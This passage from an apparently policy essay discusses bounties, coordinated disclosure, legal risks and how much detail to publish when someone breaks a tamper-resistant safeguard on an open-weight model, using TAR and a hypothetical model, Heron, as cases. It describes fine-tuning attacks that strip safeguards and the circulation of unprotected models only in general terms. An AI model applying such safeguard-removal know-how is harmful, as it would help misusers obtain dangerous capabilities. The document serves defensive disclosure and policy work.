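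Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its terms give an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a biological or chemical jailbreak. Someone who uses that address may still lack legal protection. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow the security policy in good faith, but that promise may not cover work the policy puts out of scope.

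### Grading a break

OpenAI and Anthropic grade the reports they pay for, and neither publishes its full rubric. A low grade saves the company money and avoids an embarrassing admission, and participants cannot appeal to an independent party. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply.

Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework scores a jailbreak on four questions:

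- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Graders may raise the final level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

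The framework covers cyber jailbreaks, and it gives odd results when applied to a broken safeguard in released weights. Removing TAR from the Llama 3 model that Tamirisa and colleagues used could completely refute their claim, yet it would score CJS-0 because the unprotected Llama 3 was already free to download. But if a developer released a much more capable model only in protected form, breaking its safeguard could score high on every question once someone posted an altered copy, and graders could raise the level further because no fix exists.

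Judges of a bounty for released weights need to decide separately whether the safeguard failed to work as claimed and how much harm could follow. The first question is easier to settle than for a hosted model because anyone with the weights and the attack can check the result against the stated threat model, so researchers wouldn't have to trust the developer's private rubric. The second still requires experts in biology or security.

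### What a report is worth after release

The value of a report to a developer is roughly

s × q × H + K − D

where q is the chance that someone would otherwise misuse the flaw, H is what the misuse would cost the developer, and s is the share of that cost a fix would prevent. K is the value of what the developer learns for later models, and D is the damage from the report itself, through bad publicity or use in court.

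Take some made-up numbers. There is a 10% chance of misuse that would cost the developer $5 million, and a fix would prevent 80% of the cost. The lessons for later models are worth $40,000 and the report does $100,000 of damage. For a hosted model, the report is worth

0.8 × 0.1 × $5,000,000 + $40,000 − $100,000 = $340,000

which easily justifies a $50,000 reward. For released weights, s is close to zero, and the report is worth

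$40,000 − $100,000 = −$60,000

so the developer would rather not receive it, even for free.

This assumes that refusing the report prevents the damage, but a researcher who has signed nothing can publish the break anyway. If the developer expects that, the $100,000 is lost in either case and it should be willing to pay up to $40,000 to learn the details. The main problem with a bounty is that it invites people to look for breaks they might otherwise never have looked for. A developer also has a bad reason to pay, since an NDA would keep customers from learning that a safeguard has failed. Secrecy can end once the developer fixes a hosted model, but it can't fix weights it has already released, so an NDA like Anthropic's could keep the break secret permanently.

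Repeated payments also make less sense after a model's weights are released. The developer of a hosted model fixes one flaw and then pays for the next, so each report improves the product. Once one cheap attack removes the safeguard from a released model, a second attack adds little unless it is much cheaper or reveals a different kind of weakness.

None of the programs above pays for showing that fine-tuning removes a safeguard from released weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge came closest. It excluded tampering, but it shows that a developer will sometimes pay for knowledge about a model it can no longer fix.

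Knowing how safeguards can be broken may be more useful to a developer that releases weights, because it can't see how people use the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. With released weights, the developer may learn of a break only if someone reports it.

A developer would get the most for its money by running the bounty before release. Anthropic's 2025 program and the one before it both tested safeguards that the company had not yet deployed. An open-weight developer could let selected researchers fine-tune the model on its own machines, to keep the weights from leaking, and postpone the release if they break the safeguard. An NDA that ends on release day would be reasonable. Such a test would involve fewer people than a public one, and a developer in a hurry might release the model even if the safeguard failed.

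### Reports as evidence of negligence

A developer may also leave a report unanswered because it worries that the report will help someone sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could stop developers from documenting risks, because the records might later help to prove negligence.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Fear of lawsuits, a shortage of staff or a badly run inbox could each explain SpaceXAI's silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony suggests OpenAI worries about lawsuits, but it is weak evidence of how the company treats reports.

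A developer that quickly fixes a flaw in a hosted model can use the same records to show that it took care, but for released weights the records may show only that the developer knew of a problem it couldn't fix. A report probably matters less to a claim about the original release, since the developer didn't have it then. It could matter a lot if the developer kept offering the model for download or used the same safeguard in its next model.

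Ignoring a report gives a developer limited protection, since the sender keeps a copy and can testify about when they sent it. Developers would have less reason to avoid reports if courts or lawmakers treated an unanswered report as worse than a documented response. But a documented response doesn't prevent the harm, and victims might reasonably object if that alone protected the developer.

### Who else might pay

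The public bears most of the harm from misuse, so a developer will tend to pay for less testing than the public would want. Other organizations might pay for some of the additional testing.

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face could act on a report immediately by adding a warning to the model's download page or removing the model. It would want users to trust the models it hosts. But it would be paying to test other companies' products, and it hosts far too many models to test them all. A report could also create legal trouble for a platform that left the model up.

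An insurer has a financial reason to find out whether a developer's safeguard works. Suppose it covers the developer for $20 million and thinks the yearly chance of a full claim is 0.5% if the safeguard works and 2% if it doesn't. Expected claims are then $100,000 or $400,000 a year. If the insurer can't tell which and charges the average of $250,000, it is off by $150,000 either way, so a $50,000 test looks worth buying. But it would have little reason to share the result with competitors, and it could avoid the problem by refusing to cover misuse of released weights. There is also no liability to insure unless courts hold developers responsible for what strangers do with downloaded models.

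Philanthropic funders don't sell models or insurance, so they can pay for embarrassing results and let researchers publish them. They could also pay for tests of academic defenses like TAR, whose developers rarely have money for a bounty. But a bounty has to last as long as people use the model, and a grant may end sooner.

A state has the broadest motive to pay for tests of safeguards, because it is responsible for public safety and pays part of the cost of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute has already helped fund a contest for breaking AI agents. A state can pay for tests without the developer's permission when the weights are public. But it may want to keep a break secret for its own intelligence work. Developers may also be wary of helping with state-funded tests after the Fable 5 export controls.

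The developer could still supply the money if someone else controlled it. When it releases a model, it might deposit $100,000 with an independent body, to be paid to whoever first breaks the safeguard within the stated threat model. The developer would expect to lose $10,000 if it thought the chance of a break was 10%, and $80,000 if it thought the chance was 80%. Making the deposit would therefore be some evidence of confidence in the safeguard, as long as the threat model wasn't so narrow that nobody could win. The independent body would decide whether a break counted, and the developer would have no power to delay payment or demand an NDA.

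## Reporting a break when no patch is possible

Most people who break a safeguard will not be working under a bounty, so they have signed nothing and must decide for themselves whom to tell. Under coordinated disclosure, the standard procedure in software security, the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it, and then publishes. This procedure is designed for flaws that can be fixed. Developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but several organizations can still do something useful if they hear about a break before the public does.

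### The procedure in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes coordinated disclosure as a cycle in which each person who learns of a flaw works out how to act on it and which other people need to know, and which ends once every useful step is complete and everyone who needs the information has it.

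CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides disclosure into six phases. A finder discovers the flaw. Someone, often the same person, reports it to the vendor (the company that makes the software) or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is. It then prepares a fix, ideally a patch. The vendor, the reporter and the coordinator publish advisories, and finally the deployers, who run the software, install the fix.

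An embargo keeps the flaw private until the advisories come out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the traditional embargo at a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected companies. Researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data gave OpenAI 90 days, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, call standard practice. The reporter keeps quiet, and in return the vendor works to fix the flaw before the deadline. This pressure seems to help, since Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up companies' patches.

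### Reporting and checking

A break is in some ways easier to report when the weights are public, because the reporter can identify the exact file and anyone can rerun the attack on it years later. The exact file matters because two versions of a safeguard can fail in different ways, as the two versions of TAR did. The developer of a hosted model needs to know which version and product the reporter used, but Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Once the developer changes a hosted model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the flaw.

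It can be harder to work out who the vendor is. Suppose academics designed a safeguard, one company trained the model, and another company released the protected version. They may not know who else has used the same method. CERT/CC faced this problem when it issued a notice about adversarial examples, which affect every classifier trained with gradient descent, the field's standard method. Notifying the inventors of gradient descent would not have fixed the flaw, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. CERT/CC concluded that the usual approach, which assumes the vendor is best able to fix a flaw, may not suit some AI problems.

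### The missing fix

CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* distinguishes remediation, which eliminates a flaw, from mitigation, which reduces its impact but leaves it in place. Vendors with no fix ready can offer mitigation, such as instructions for switching off the affected feature. CERT/CC regards mitigation as a temporary solution at best, but it is the only option for released weights.

People install software patches to protect themselves, but a tamper-resistant safeguard restrains the person who holds the weights. If a developer releases a new version with a stronger safeguard, someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old copy, however easy the new one is to get. Only honest users will switch, such as a company that runs the model for customers and doesn't want them to misuse it.

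The closest comparison in software is internet-connected devices, whose owners may have to replace the hardware to remove a flaw. CERT/CC expects this to happen slowly, if at all. Unlike these owners, who want the flaw fixed, someone who has downloaded a model may not want its safeguards repaired.

An advisory can be useful even without a fix. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one, which was controversial. For a released model with a broken safeguard, the equivalent advice would be to treat every copy of the model as unprotected, and to switch to another if the safeguard was the reason for choosing it.

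### What an embargo can still achieve

When no patch is possible, the best reason to keep a break quiet is usually that the developer hasn't yet released another model with the same safeguard. If a larger model is due in a month, nobody outside the developer has a copy, so the developer can still delay it, change the safeguard, or test the model on the assumption that the safeguard will fail. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers limited access before it publishes the weights. A break reported during that stage can still change the developer's decision about whether to publish them.

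Other developers may be about to release models with the same defense. CERT/CC advises people who find a flaw in a shared component to notify others who use it. For an academic defense, its authors are probably the best source of names, since they may have heard from developers trying to use their code.

Hosting platforms can label or remove the model and its derivatives, the modified versions that other people have uploaded. Labels matter because the maker of a derivative may repeat the original claim about tamper resistance on its page without having tested that claim.

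Companies that host the model can add filters outside it. These don't stop someone who runs the model at home, but many would-be misusers lack the hardware or skill to do that. If a company also lets customers fine-tune the model, it can check their training data for signs of the attack.

During an embargo, however, people keep downloading the model, many of them in the belief that the safeguard works. If they download it 30,000 times a week, they would make about 386,000 more copies during a 90-day embargo and 90,000 during a three-week one. The developer could suspend downloads, but then outsiders would guess that something was wrong and start looking for it.

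This is a reason to keep the embargo to weeks rather than months. The reporter can ask each recipient what it intends to do and how long it needs, then publish once the last useful step is complete. A developer's request for six months to "work on a fix" is justified only if the fix is for an unreleased model.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer, Northfield, has released a model called Heron. Its safeguard is supposed to prevent 1,000 steps of fine-tuning from restoring dangerous biological knowledge. A university group designed the safeguard, and a second developer, Calloway, plans to use it too. One platform hosts Heron and 4,000 models derived from it, and six companies run Heron for customers. Five weeks before Northfield is due to release a larger model, Heron 2, a researcher finds an attack that restores most of the knowledge in 300 steps.

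| Day | Who hears of the break | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northfield and a coordinator | Acknowledge the report within three days and rerun the attack |
| 7 | The university group and Calloway | Test their own versions and hold back unreleased models |
| 10 | The hosting platform | List the derivatives, write warnings and decide what to remove |
| 14 | The six companies running Heron | Add filters and check customers' fine-tuning data |
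| 28 | Everyone | Stop relying on the safeguard and correct claims about it |

The first report contains the safeguard's claim and threat model, the exact file attacked, the results of several runs, and the researcher's planned publication date. It leaves out the model's harmful answers because test scores are enough to show the knowledge has returned. The coordinator gets the same report on the same day, so that a neutral party can confirm when Northfield first heard of the break.

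If Northfield hasn't replied by day 3, the coordinator tries other contacts. CERT/CC recommends giving vendors a chance to resolve a flaw before publication. If a vendor's past behavior makes that infeasible, CERT/CC still sees a benefit in telling the public. The researcher doesn't need Northfield's agreement to warn the others on schedule, since they can check the result themselves.

By day 7, Northfield has reproduced the attack and must decide whether to postpone the release of Heron 2. The researcher can't force a delay. But the break will be public by day 28, a week before the planned release, so if Northfield goes ahead, anyone considering Heron 2 will know that its safeguard has failed in the smaller model.

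The platform needs the most preparation. It can easily find derivatives whose makers named Heron as the parent model. For the rest, it needs tools that recognize a model's origin from its weights or behavior, which Casper and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Some derivatives will have lost the safeguard long ago, through careless fine-tuning or on purpose, but the platform can put the same warning on every derivative because none offers reliable protection.

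The makers of the 4,000 derivatives hear on day 28, along with everyone else. This may seem unfair to them, but telling them earlier would end the embargo. Suppose each of the 11 organizations told in private has a 1% chance of leaking the news. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10%

which is tolerable. If 4,000 more people hear, and each is ten times less likely to leak, the chance that at least one of them does is

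1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The researcher might make an exception for a few derivatives with very many users. The platform can message the makers of the others when the advisory comes out.

The advisory says that Heron's safeguard fails within its stated threat model, that no fix exists for copies already downloaded, and that users should treat every copy as unprotected. It identifies the affected files, lists what the platform and the six companies have done, and includes Northfield's response. If somebody else publishes the break on day 12, the coordinator alerts the six companies that day and releases the advisory early, even if it is unfinished.

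### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Several researchers have proposed adapting the software procedure to AI, mostly for hosted models. The proposal by Cattell and colleagues starts with a document that the developer publishes alongside the model, describing the model's intent and scope. The intent is what the model is for, with measurable targets where possible, and the scope sets limits and lists known problems. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior that falls outside both.

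A reporter submits examples of the behavior. The developer may reject them as unsupported, out of scope or consistent with what the model is intended to do, and the reporter may then appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues want a panel because the developer of a hosted model is sometimes the only one who can verify a flaw. Released weights would make the panel's job easier because it could run the attack itself.

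This proposal's scope section bars reports of problems that the developer does not intend to fix or cannot fix within a year, including fundamental flaws with no remedy. One sample entry describes a language model with no protections and rules out reports of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads.

Rejecting reports of known problems seems reasonable when a developer has been frank about them from the start. OpenAI warned that people could fine-tune gpt-oss to get past refusals, so a report showing this would tell it nothing new. This policy works less well for a model with a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard. After the first confirmed break, the developer could list fine-tuning attacks as a known problem and reject every later report, even of an attack that costs a hundredth as much. The document listing known problems should therefore state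 what the cheapest known attack costs, and a much cheaper one should count as a new flaw.

Cattell and colleagues also want developers to extend a model's scope when many people use it in a way the developer didn't plan for. They suggest a threshold based on the share of users or the number of deployments. The developer of a downloaded model can't count either, although download figures might be a rough substitute. Cattell and colleagues' plan to save the evidence from each accepted report and rerun it on later versions would carry over easily to downloaded models. In the example above, the attack on Heron would become a test that Heron 2 has to pass.

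### FLARE-AI and the work before it

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, trace a separate line of work. It began with a call for legal protection for researchers, followed by a trial with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacking conference. In 2025, Longpre and others set out best practices for third-party disclosure. Longpre and colleagues drew on this work in deciding to accept reports of every kind of flaw. They define a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a broken safeguard counts whether or not anyone can fix it. But the definition doesn't distinguish fixable flaws from unfixable ones, and the recipient of a report needs to know which kind it describes.

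The team then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, after comparing twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four of the twelve take reports only about one company's products, and only three accept anonymous reports. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

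With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first three questions are yes-or-no: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers for Heron would be no, yes and no, which should produce a vulnerability report, one of the tool's four report types. The researcher can download the report or choose who gets it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the possible recipients include model developers, hosting platforms, government agencies and the institute that runs CERT/CC.

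FLARE-AI reports can carry an embargo request and the reporter's plans for publication. Coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know publication plans to set priorities, but only two of the twelve existing forms ask for them. The paper mentions only three statuses for a flaw, "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated", and none of them fits Heron. Northfield might leave the report at "investigating" for years, or mark it "remediated" when Heron 2 comes out, even though hundreds of thousands of people still have the broken version. A status for "no fix for existing copies" would be easy to add, since the tool is open source and its designers expect others to extend it.

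Derivatives are a harder problem. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so a report on Heron would not automatically reach anyone responsible for its 4,000 derivatives. The hosting platform would have to forward it to them.

The tool is also at an early stage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as sending reports into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues called it a demo at launch and said only a few organizations were receiving reports. For now, someone with an urgent break should also contact the developer and CERT/CC directly.

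Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers looking for unpatched ones. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing nothing by default. The danger is greater with released weights, because a description of a working attack stays useful as long as anyone has the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder from a fund supplied by developers and publish statistics, including how long each developer took to fix its flaws. Their proposal concerns jailbreaks that developers can fix. Developers can't fix weights they have already released, so for those models the clearinghouse should instead publish how long the developer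 took to warn users.

### The breaker's legal position

A researcher who tests a downloaded copy can't lose an account, but can still violate a license or a law.

The gpt-oss license allows modification, while other licenses forbid certain uses. Read strictly, a ban on weapons-related use could cover a test that includes questions about weapons. A protected model may also come with the license of the model it was built on. Anyone attacking the version of TAR built on Llama 3, for example, has to consider Meta's terms as well as the defenders' wishes.

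License terms are often hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited it. Weak enforcement shouldn't reassure researchers much, since a company can find and sue a named academic far more easily than a foreign military.

The legal danger is clearest with child sexual abuse material. Possessing it can be a crime regardless of the reason, even if the images are synthetic. Someone who tests whether an image model's safeguard blocks such material may therefore commit a crime if the safeguard fails, and another by attaching the evidence to a report. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. FLARE-AI blocks these reports and directs people to the proper authorities. Child safety organizations suggested allowing a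 separate report that names the model and the risk but contains no prompts or images.

Information about weapons raises a similar question, though the law varies by country. The risk probably grows when a researcher shares a model's answers. Multiple-choice tests like those used on TAR help limit this risk because researchers can report a score without sharing any instructions.

American researchers may also worry about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office grants limited exemptions for security research. These need renewal, and comments on the latest petitions were due on September 28, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. It is doubtful that a tamper-resistant safeguard counts as such a lock, because it limits what a model will do rather than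 who can copy it.

### What a safe harbor would cover

A safe harbor is usually a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report responsibly. The promise not to ban doesn't help someone who already has the weights. The promise not to sue helps more, because it removes the threat of a claim under the license, but it binds only the developer who makes it. Prosecutors can still bring a case, and if the developer built on another company's model, so can that company.

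Only legislation could remove those risks. Cattell and colleagues call for legal protection similar to the protection for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues report that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU encourage immunity for researchers who work within authorized disclosure frameworks. That condition could exclude people who test downloaded models, since they don't need the developer to give them access and may never have asked for its authorization.

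A developer could address part of the problem by expressly allowing people, in the license, to try to break the safeguard for research and to report the results. The license is supposed to accompany every copy, so the permission could also cover tests of derivatives. The license still couldn't authorize anything the law forbids.

### Whether anyone has to report a break

Article 73 of the EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a flaw as something that may not have harmed anyone yet. If regulators make the same distinction, a researcher's discovery that Heron's safeguard fails would not trigger a report. A later attack using the break might, if the system counted as high-risk. Investigators would then want to know when Northfield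 first heard of the problem.

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling downstream users about risks. Telling users about a break would fit the last of these, but the code is voluntary and can't require it.

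The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has stricter deadlines. *Policy Pulse* lists obligations to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, starting on September 11, 2026. The Act applies to makers of software, and it isn't clear that a file of weights counts as software by itself. A broken safeguard may not count as a vulnerability either. Cattell and colleagues note that the main international catalog of software flaws defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Someone who retrains a private copy of Heron hasn't broken into anyone's system. The Act would more likely apply to a product that contains Heron and relies on its safeguard.

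California and New York have also passed laws on the most capable models. Whether these laws cover a break depends on what triggers the duty to report. A duty triggered by a safeguard failure might cover a researcher's finding about weights that the developer released, but one triggered only by actual harm or the theft of weights wouldn't.

Filing through FLARE-AI would not satisfy any of these laws by itself, because the tool doesn't prepare submissions for regulators. Incident laws also don't require anyone to notify the people who could act on a break before it does harm. A more useful rule for released models would require the developer to warn hosting platforms, and companies known to run the model, within a few days of confirming a break.

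## How much of a break to publish, and when

In the Heron example, everyone learns on day 28 that the safeguard has failed. The researcher still has to decide how much to publish about the attack, and how soon. A detailed account lets others check the result, but it also lets them repeat the attack on any existing copy of the model, and Northfield can never protect those copies.

### Five levels of detail

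A breaker can publish anything from a one-sentence warning to a working model with the safeguard gone.

| What the breaker publishes | What defenders gain | What other researchers gain | What misusers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that the safeguard failed | They can stop relying on it | They know there is a flaw to find | They know an attack is worth trying |
| The kind of attack and its cost | They can judge whether similar safeguards are at risk | They can narrow their search | They save some searching |
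| The full method | They can test their own models | They can check the result and build on it | Skilled people can repeat the attack |
| Code | They can test quickly | They can repeat exactly the same attack | People with little skill can run it |
| Modified weights | Almost nothing more | They can confirm that the harmful ability returned | They need only download a file |

Most people who rely on a safeguard need to know only that it fails within its stated threat model and roughly what resources the attack requires. A company choosing a model can act on that without seeing the attack. Developers who use a similar safeguard need the attack method to test their own models, but whoever broke the safeguard can send it to them privately.

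People who want to misuse a model gain most from code and modified weights. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A written method helps skilled people who hadn't thought of the attack. Code widens the zone to include people with much less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published weights to help mainly people who can't afford to train a model. But removing a safeguard is usually cheap, so modified weights would mainly help people who don't know how to remove it.

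Researchers rarely have a good reason to publish modified weights. Others can't tell from the weights how the breaker removed the safeguard or whether the attack stayed within the threat model. Publishing them also saves people who want to misuse the model the work of breaking it.

Some attacks are too simple to describe only in part. Qi and colleagues broke TAR partly by repeating the attacks in the TAR paper and keeping the best run. Even a general description of that attack reveals the whole method. Keeping it secret would also protect very little, since someone who wants to remove a safeguard will probably try more than once.

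### The case for publishing everything at once

While a break stays secret, people keep trusting a safeguard that doesn't work. A developer may put it into a stronger model, or a company may choose a model because it has that safeguard. A public warning can prevent this, but only if people believe it.

Full publication makes the warning much easier to believe. Breakers can be wrong, as the critics of Ensemble Everything Everywhere partly were, and their errors are harder to catch if they withhold the method. Withholding it also lets defenders reply that the attack must have exceeded their threat model, and outsiders can't tell who is right. With the code and the original weights, any competent lab could settle the dispute.

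Misusers may also know the attack already. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses with existing techniques, and a criminal who found such an attack would have no reason to announce it. If misusers already know an attack, withholding it mostly deprives honest people of the information.

Publicity also puts pressure on developers. Schneier's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* introduces a talk by Kendra Albert on how this worked in software. Thirty years ago, supporters of full disclosure argued that companies wouldn't fix their flaws unless someone exposed them publicly. Albert complains that legal agreements now silence researchers while companies leave the flaws in place. Public pressure can't repair a model that people have already downloaded, but it might make a developer withdraw a false claim or test its next model more thoroughly. Reporting only that the safeguards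 failed would probably create most of that pressure.

Designers of new safeguards have the strongest case for seeing the details of a break. For example, Qi and colleagues' finding about instability early in fine-tuning helps anyone building a successor to TAR, and it would be very hard to explain without describing the attack.

### Why the software argument is weaker here

Many arguments for openness in AI come from software security, where Shevlane and Dafoe think they often hold. In their framework, publication tends to help defense more than offense under four conditions:

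- Attackers would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway.
- Defenders would not have obtained it, or would not have known that they had a problem.
- An effective fix exists.
- The fix reaches the people who need it cheaply and quickly.

Software flaws often meet all four conditions. Attackers have a constant supply of flaws to find, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs update themselves. A break of released weights meets neither of the last two conditions, at least for existing copies.

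Shevlane and Dafoe's closest comparison is with mechanical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The owner of a building could still pay for new locks, but nobody can make a misuser replace an old copy of Heron with a safer one.

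The second condition favors publishing the fact that a safeguard failed. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant if defenders already know about the danger. Everyone in the field knows that fine-tuning removes ordinary refusals, so another warning adds little. But a developer who has read that a safeguard survives 1,000 steps of fine-tuning may believe it, and a warning would then be valuable.

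They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered AI research in general, such as text generators and fake voices, and left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. A text generator gives misusers a new tool, while a paper on a broken safeguard also corrects a false claim about safety. Their framework therefore supports withholding code more strongly than withholding the finding itself.

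### What a delay buys

A breaker can keep an attack secret only until somebody else finds it. Suppose that others find it at a steady rate of r per month. The chance that they do so within T months is

1 − e^(−rT)

At a rate of 0.2 a month, the chance over a three-month delay is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for broken safeguards, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

For a hosted model, a three-month delay can end in a fix. In 55% of cases, nobody else finds the attack during the delay, and it no longer works when the breaker publishes it. For released weights, the attack works just as well after three months as before. The delay only postpones exposure until people who might misuse the model have something better and stop using it.

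The average time that the attack stays secret is

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Suppose misusers would want the model for 24 months after the break.

| Rate of rediscovery | Chance within 3 months | Average secrecy with a 3-month delay | Average secrecy if the breaker never publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a month | 45% | 2.3 months | 5.0 months |
| 0.02 a month | 6% | 2.9 months | 19.1 months |

At the higher rate, even never disclosing the break keeps the attack from misusers for only about five of the 24 months. For the other 19 months, misusers could have the attack while honest users still trust the safeguard. At the lower rate, withholding the method protects the public for most of the model's useful life.

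A three-month delay does little to reduce misuse at either rate, so a short embargo is worthwhile mainly for what developers, platforms and hosting companies do during it. If there is also a good reason to keep the method secret, it has to stay secret for much longer than the embargo.

Announcing the failure while withholding the method may encourage people to look for it. In 2019, OpenAI similarly announced its GPT-2 text generator but held back the largest version. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Suppose an announcement raises the rate of rediscovery from 0.02 to 0.05 a month. The method would then stay secret for an average of about 14 of the 24 months, down from 19. Losing those five months seems worthwhile, because everyone who relied on the safeguard learns immediately that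 it failed.

The rate should be high for simple attacks and low for attacks like the one on SIKE, which experts missed for a decade. It may also be rising, because Lawfare reports that AI tools are helping researchers find software flaws faster, and the same tools could plausibly speed up the search for ways around a safeguard.

The value of r also depends on whose discoveries it counts. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that a group may as well publish because another soon will. On their view, r should count only discoveries by misusers, since other researchers could also choose to hold back. If misusers account for a quarter of the rate of 0.2, the chance of rediscovery within three months drops from 45% to 14%. The lower figure applies only if other researchers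 do hold back, because withholding an attack protects nobody once another group publishes it.

The calculation assumes that once one outsider finds the attack, everyone who would misuse it has it. Some criminals who found it would keep it to themselves, so withholding the attack from publication prevents somewhat more misuse than these figures suggest.

### What misusers already have

The marginal risk of a publication is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do. This risk now looks very small for publishing a way to break ordinary refusal training on a modest model.

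Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in the West Point counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that models without safeguards circulate as freely as the originals on the same public platforms. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of such models. Hadley's team asked 27 models for help with terrorism, trying each request once and without a jailbreak. Two of them, publicly available versions without safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, about a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave real help beyond what a web search would return.

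Someone who wants a compliant model therefore doesn't have to break anything. Tools for removing safeguards are public too. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, *TamperBench*'s developers released the toolkit as open source and hope other researchers will improve it.

A model that complies with a request may still carry it out badly, and Hadley notes that models can perform worse after someone removes their refusals. He also wants more testing of the kind his organization does. But anyone can easily check his main point about availability by searching the platforms.

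The marginal risk could be much higher for very capable models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared models from two families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards uncovered more dangerous capability in larger models. Hadley writes that outsiders don't know whether the newest and largest open models resist having their safeguards removed.

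The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is too large to run at home, but someone could host an altered copy and sell access to it. Even so, publishing a way to break its safeguards wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. In a joint British and American government evaluation, the safeguards didn't stop the model from trying to develop software exploits, so there was little protection against that kind of misuse to remove.

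How much a published break helps misusers depends on how the model compares with the best unprotected model that anyone can download. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge once its safeguard is removed. The break gives misusers a gain of 2 points if the best unprotected model scores 78, but 30 points if it scores 50.

Such a lead shrinks over time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a developer released a model as good as the best closed ones, unprotected rivals might therefore catch up within about a year. The breaker could then publish the method at little extra risk, perhaps long before people stopped using the model. Secrecy can end once rivals match the model's test scores, whether or not the developer consents.

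### Small research models and highly capable ones

Someone who breaks TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model should publish the full method and code immediately. The unprotected Llama 3 was already free to download, so publication gives misusers almost nothing. It also lets researchers check the result and test the next defense against the same attack. The breaker should delay publication only if a developer is about to use the same safeguard in a stronger model.

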